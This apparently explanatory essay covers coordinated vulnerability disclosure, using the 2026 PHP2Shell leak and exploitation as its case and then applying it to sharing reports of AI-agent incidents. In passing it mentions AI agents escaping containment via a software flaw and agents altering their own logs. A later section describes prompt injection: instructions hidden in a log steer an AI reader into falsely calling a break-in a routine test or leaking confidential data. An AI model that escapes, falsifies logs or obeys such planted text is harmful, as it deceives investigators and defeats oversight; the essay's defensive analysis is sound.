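According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the official announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Even on a cautious reading, the hourly rate rose more than tenfold. The total later reached millions.

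Successful attacks were much rarer. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation by the afternoon of 26 October. Attackers had broken into decoys. One researcher, who had deliberately made the decoy servers easy to attack, recorded 35 break-ins.

Reports of real victims came later. Dream, a security company, found that attackers had breached 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October and focused on Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Some of the servers reportedly belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. Check Point, which also sells security equipment, reported attacks on its own products from 30 October, in some cases with destructive tools, according to Infosecurity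 Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

About three weeks after the fix, ITPro still counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether security professionals had overreacted.

These campaigns began after the official release, so they are not evidence that the leaks caused break-ins. Earlier victims may still emerge, since breaches often come to light weeks or months later. Slow patching exposed many more organisations than the leaks did, and for longer. Nearly a week after the release, 32.5 million PHP services still showed vulnerable version numbers, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), although some may have been patched without the number changing.

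### What carries over to incidents

PHP2Shell was a disclosure of vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The embargo made sense because most users could not repair PHP until its developers released a fix. By contrast, the owner of a stolen access token can usually cancel it immediately. Keeping the theft secret from the owner does not protect them, because the thief already has the token.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* argues that many security teams closed their PHP2Shell cases too early, because the fix did not cancel passwords and keys that intruders had already stolen. One form of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a malicious program for investigators to find.

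A company may still need to keep some facts about an incident confidential, such as the unrepaired flaw in JFrog's package store that OpenAI's agents used to escape. It may also need to delay disclosure for a few hours while it removes an intruder who would destroy evidence if alerted.

PHP's announcement on 20 October showed that a warning can be useful without explaining the flaw. Wikimedia shut down vulnerable services, and the EU's cybersecurity response team advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider isolating their systems. But Wikimedia's shutdown also disabled volunteer tools used to fight vandalism on Wikipedia, so a warning without a fix is easier to justify for a severe flaw than for a minor one.

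Embargoes work less well for flaws in AI models than for flaws in ordinary software. Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a model may require retraining it. A developer might also make a jailbreak work less often without ever stopping it completely. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed might never end, so the developer and the person who found the flaw should agree on an end date.

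### When private notice works better

As an invented example of the harm early publication could do, suppose 200 companies depend on a flawed product and each needs 10 days to act on a warning. Each company's daily chance of being compromised is 1% while the flaw is private and 5% once it is public.

If the flaw stays private, the chance of compromise over ten days is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If the supplier publishes it on the first day, the chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Warning everyone privately instead of publishing the flaw would therefore reduce the expected number of compromises from about 80 to 19.

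A private notice probably won't reach everyone. Suppose it reaches 160 of the companies, and the other 40 hear about the flaw only when the supplier publishes it ten days later. If attackers already know about the flaw, each unprotected company faces the 5% daily risk from the start, whatever the supplier does.

| Supplier's choice | Expected compromises if attackers don't know | Expected compromises if attackers already know |
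|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 80 | 80 |
| Notify privately, then publish after 10 days | 34 | 90 |

Private notice is much better if attackers don't know about the flaw. If they do, it is slightly worse, because the 40 companies the supplier missed lose ten days. With these numbers, the supplier should notify privately first unless it thinks there is more than about an 83% chance that attackers already know. If the notice could reach only half of the companies, that threshold would fall to about 51%.

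Lorenc argued, in effect, that PHP was already in the right-hand column. The attempt on Amazon's decoy on 17 October gives that some support, but one attempt doesn't show that many attackers knew how to exploit the flaws. PHP had reserved the right to release the fixes early if attacks began, so taking the evidence to PHP would have given the other companies distributing the fixes a chance to release them at the same time.

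Nobody has measured how much publication raises the daily risk, and the PHP case shows why attempts are a poor guide to it. The ten-day figure is also a rough guess. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing fixes. Over 43 days, the chances in the example would be about 35% and 89%. A company can cancel a stolen token much faster, so publication would add less risk.

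### Early accounts are often wrong

Security companies made mistakes in the rush to report attacks on PHP. Sophos reported a successful break-in at a customer, then withdrew the claim on 22 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. SC Media reports that Palo Alto Networks' research team retracted its statement that an attack on a European government agency involved PHP2Shell, because it could not confirm how the attacker got in. The early confusion about Modal in July was similar. Such mistakes can damage an innocent company's reputation or make investigators search the wrong system.

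Official silence can also let errors spread. The first leaked posts gave the flaws a severity score of 10 out of 10 instead of 9.2, and PHP's announcement came more than four hours later. Reassuring reports can be misleading too. On 26 October no victims were publicly known, but the campaign Dream later described had begun three days earlier.

Labeling early findings as provisional and correcting them quickly can limit the harm from such errors. A request to cancel a stolen token doesn't need to wait until the facts are settled.

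### Personal data and trade secrets

Besides personal data, an agent's records may contain private code and other trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might break into a company that is legally required to report incidents just to make it reveal its secrets in the report.

Sending each recipient only what it needs avoids much of this risk. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court cases.

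For standardised reports, they recommend replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains several incidents. For example, "children's hospital, Malta, X-ray software, 3 March" could identify the victim even without a name. "Healthcare, EU, first quarter" probably wouldn't, but another hospital could no longer tell whether the incident involved software like its own, so it would need a separate private notice.

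Even averages can reveal a company's confidential data. Suppose an exchange publishes the average time companies took to detect an incident whenever a category contains at least five reports. A company could file four fake reports of 10 days each. If a competitor filed the only other report and the published average were 18 days, the company could work out that the competitor had taken 50 days. The exchange would therefore need to verify who files reports and limit how much one company can influence a category's average.

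Companies that fear exposing trade secrets may report less. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation law as a counterexample, because it requires reporting, requires that identifying details be removed, and avoids punishing people who report. Trade secret protection should still have limits. A model's design may be a trade secret, but the date staff first noticed that an agent had escaped is unlikely to be one.

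### Stolen and falsified reports

An exchange that collected detailed reports of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. Limiting access helps, but each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each of 100 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. In the PHP case, advice may have leaked even though it had gone to only a few critical infrastructure providers.

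The exchange can reduce the damage from a theft by storing less. Companies could keep the raw logs themselves and remove working passwords and keys from their reports. A thief who broke into the exchange would then learn about incidents but find it harder to repeat them. But the exchange would depend on each company to preserve its evidence honestly.

That evidence may already be false, since an agent may be able to alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knew what the reports recorded could design an attack that didn't appear in them.

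Using AI to write the reports gives attackers another way to interfere with them. For example, an attacker could leave instructions in a log for any AI model that reads it to describe the break-in as a routine test. An agent that followed those instructions would write a false report even though nobody had altered the log. Attackers could also trick the agent into including confidential data.

Researchers have barely studied such attacks on investigations of AI agents, so nobody knows how well the available defences work. A sensible precaution is to compare the agent's records with records it could not reach, such as the victim's logs. Sharing evidence with victims would also help, because a false record is easier to maintain when only one company can see it.

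### Who should learn what, and when

Under staged release, each audience gets the details it can use when it can use them. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

| Information | Who should get it first | When to tell others |
|---|---|---|
| A request to cancel a stolen key | The key's owner | Immediately, if the owner is hard to find |
| A workaround that reveals little about the flaw | Everyone who may be affected | Immediately |
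| Instructions for exploiting a flaw | Whoever can repair it | After users have had time to install the fix |
| Signs that a system has been attacked | Affected parties and their security teams | Once publication won't help the intruder hide |
| How an agent escaped | Developers with similar systems | Once the company has closed the gap |
| A victim's name | The victim, and authorities that need it | When the victim agrees |
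| Personal data and working keys in logs | Investigators who need them | Never |

The PHP team used a version of this approach for a less serious flaw. On 23 October, it advised users to change a setting and explained which unusual systems were at risk, according to its *News Archive* (2026). It held back the full advisory until the next regular release on 19 November.

Any embargo needs an end date, because the people responsible for a repair may otherwise keep postponing it. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, but had struggled to find a fix that wouldn't break other software. PHP released a fix 71 days after Calif reported a working attack. A deadline might have prompted an earlier repair, although the maintainers had few staff and didn't at first realise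 how serious the problem was.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it finds in other companies' software, sets no strict timelines. OpenAI reports flaws privately by default but may publish them if it has credible evidence that attackers are using them, or if the vendor fails to act. These exceptions are sensible, but a fixed publication date would be easier for outsiders to check. The parties could still extend it if the repair proved difficult, or publish earlier if attacks began.

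Recipients also need to know that there is an embargo. The consultant who posted the PHP flaws' CVE numbers on a public forum later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo. The contact had heard the same from someone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that the security industry's sharing labels are not legally binding and work only because people choose to respect them. Putting the label and the embargo's end date in the warning itself would make them less likely to be lost when someone forwards it.
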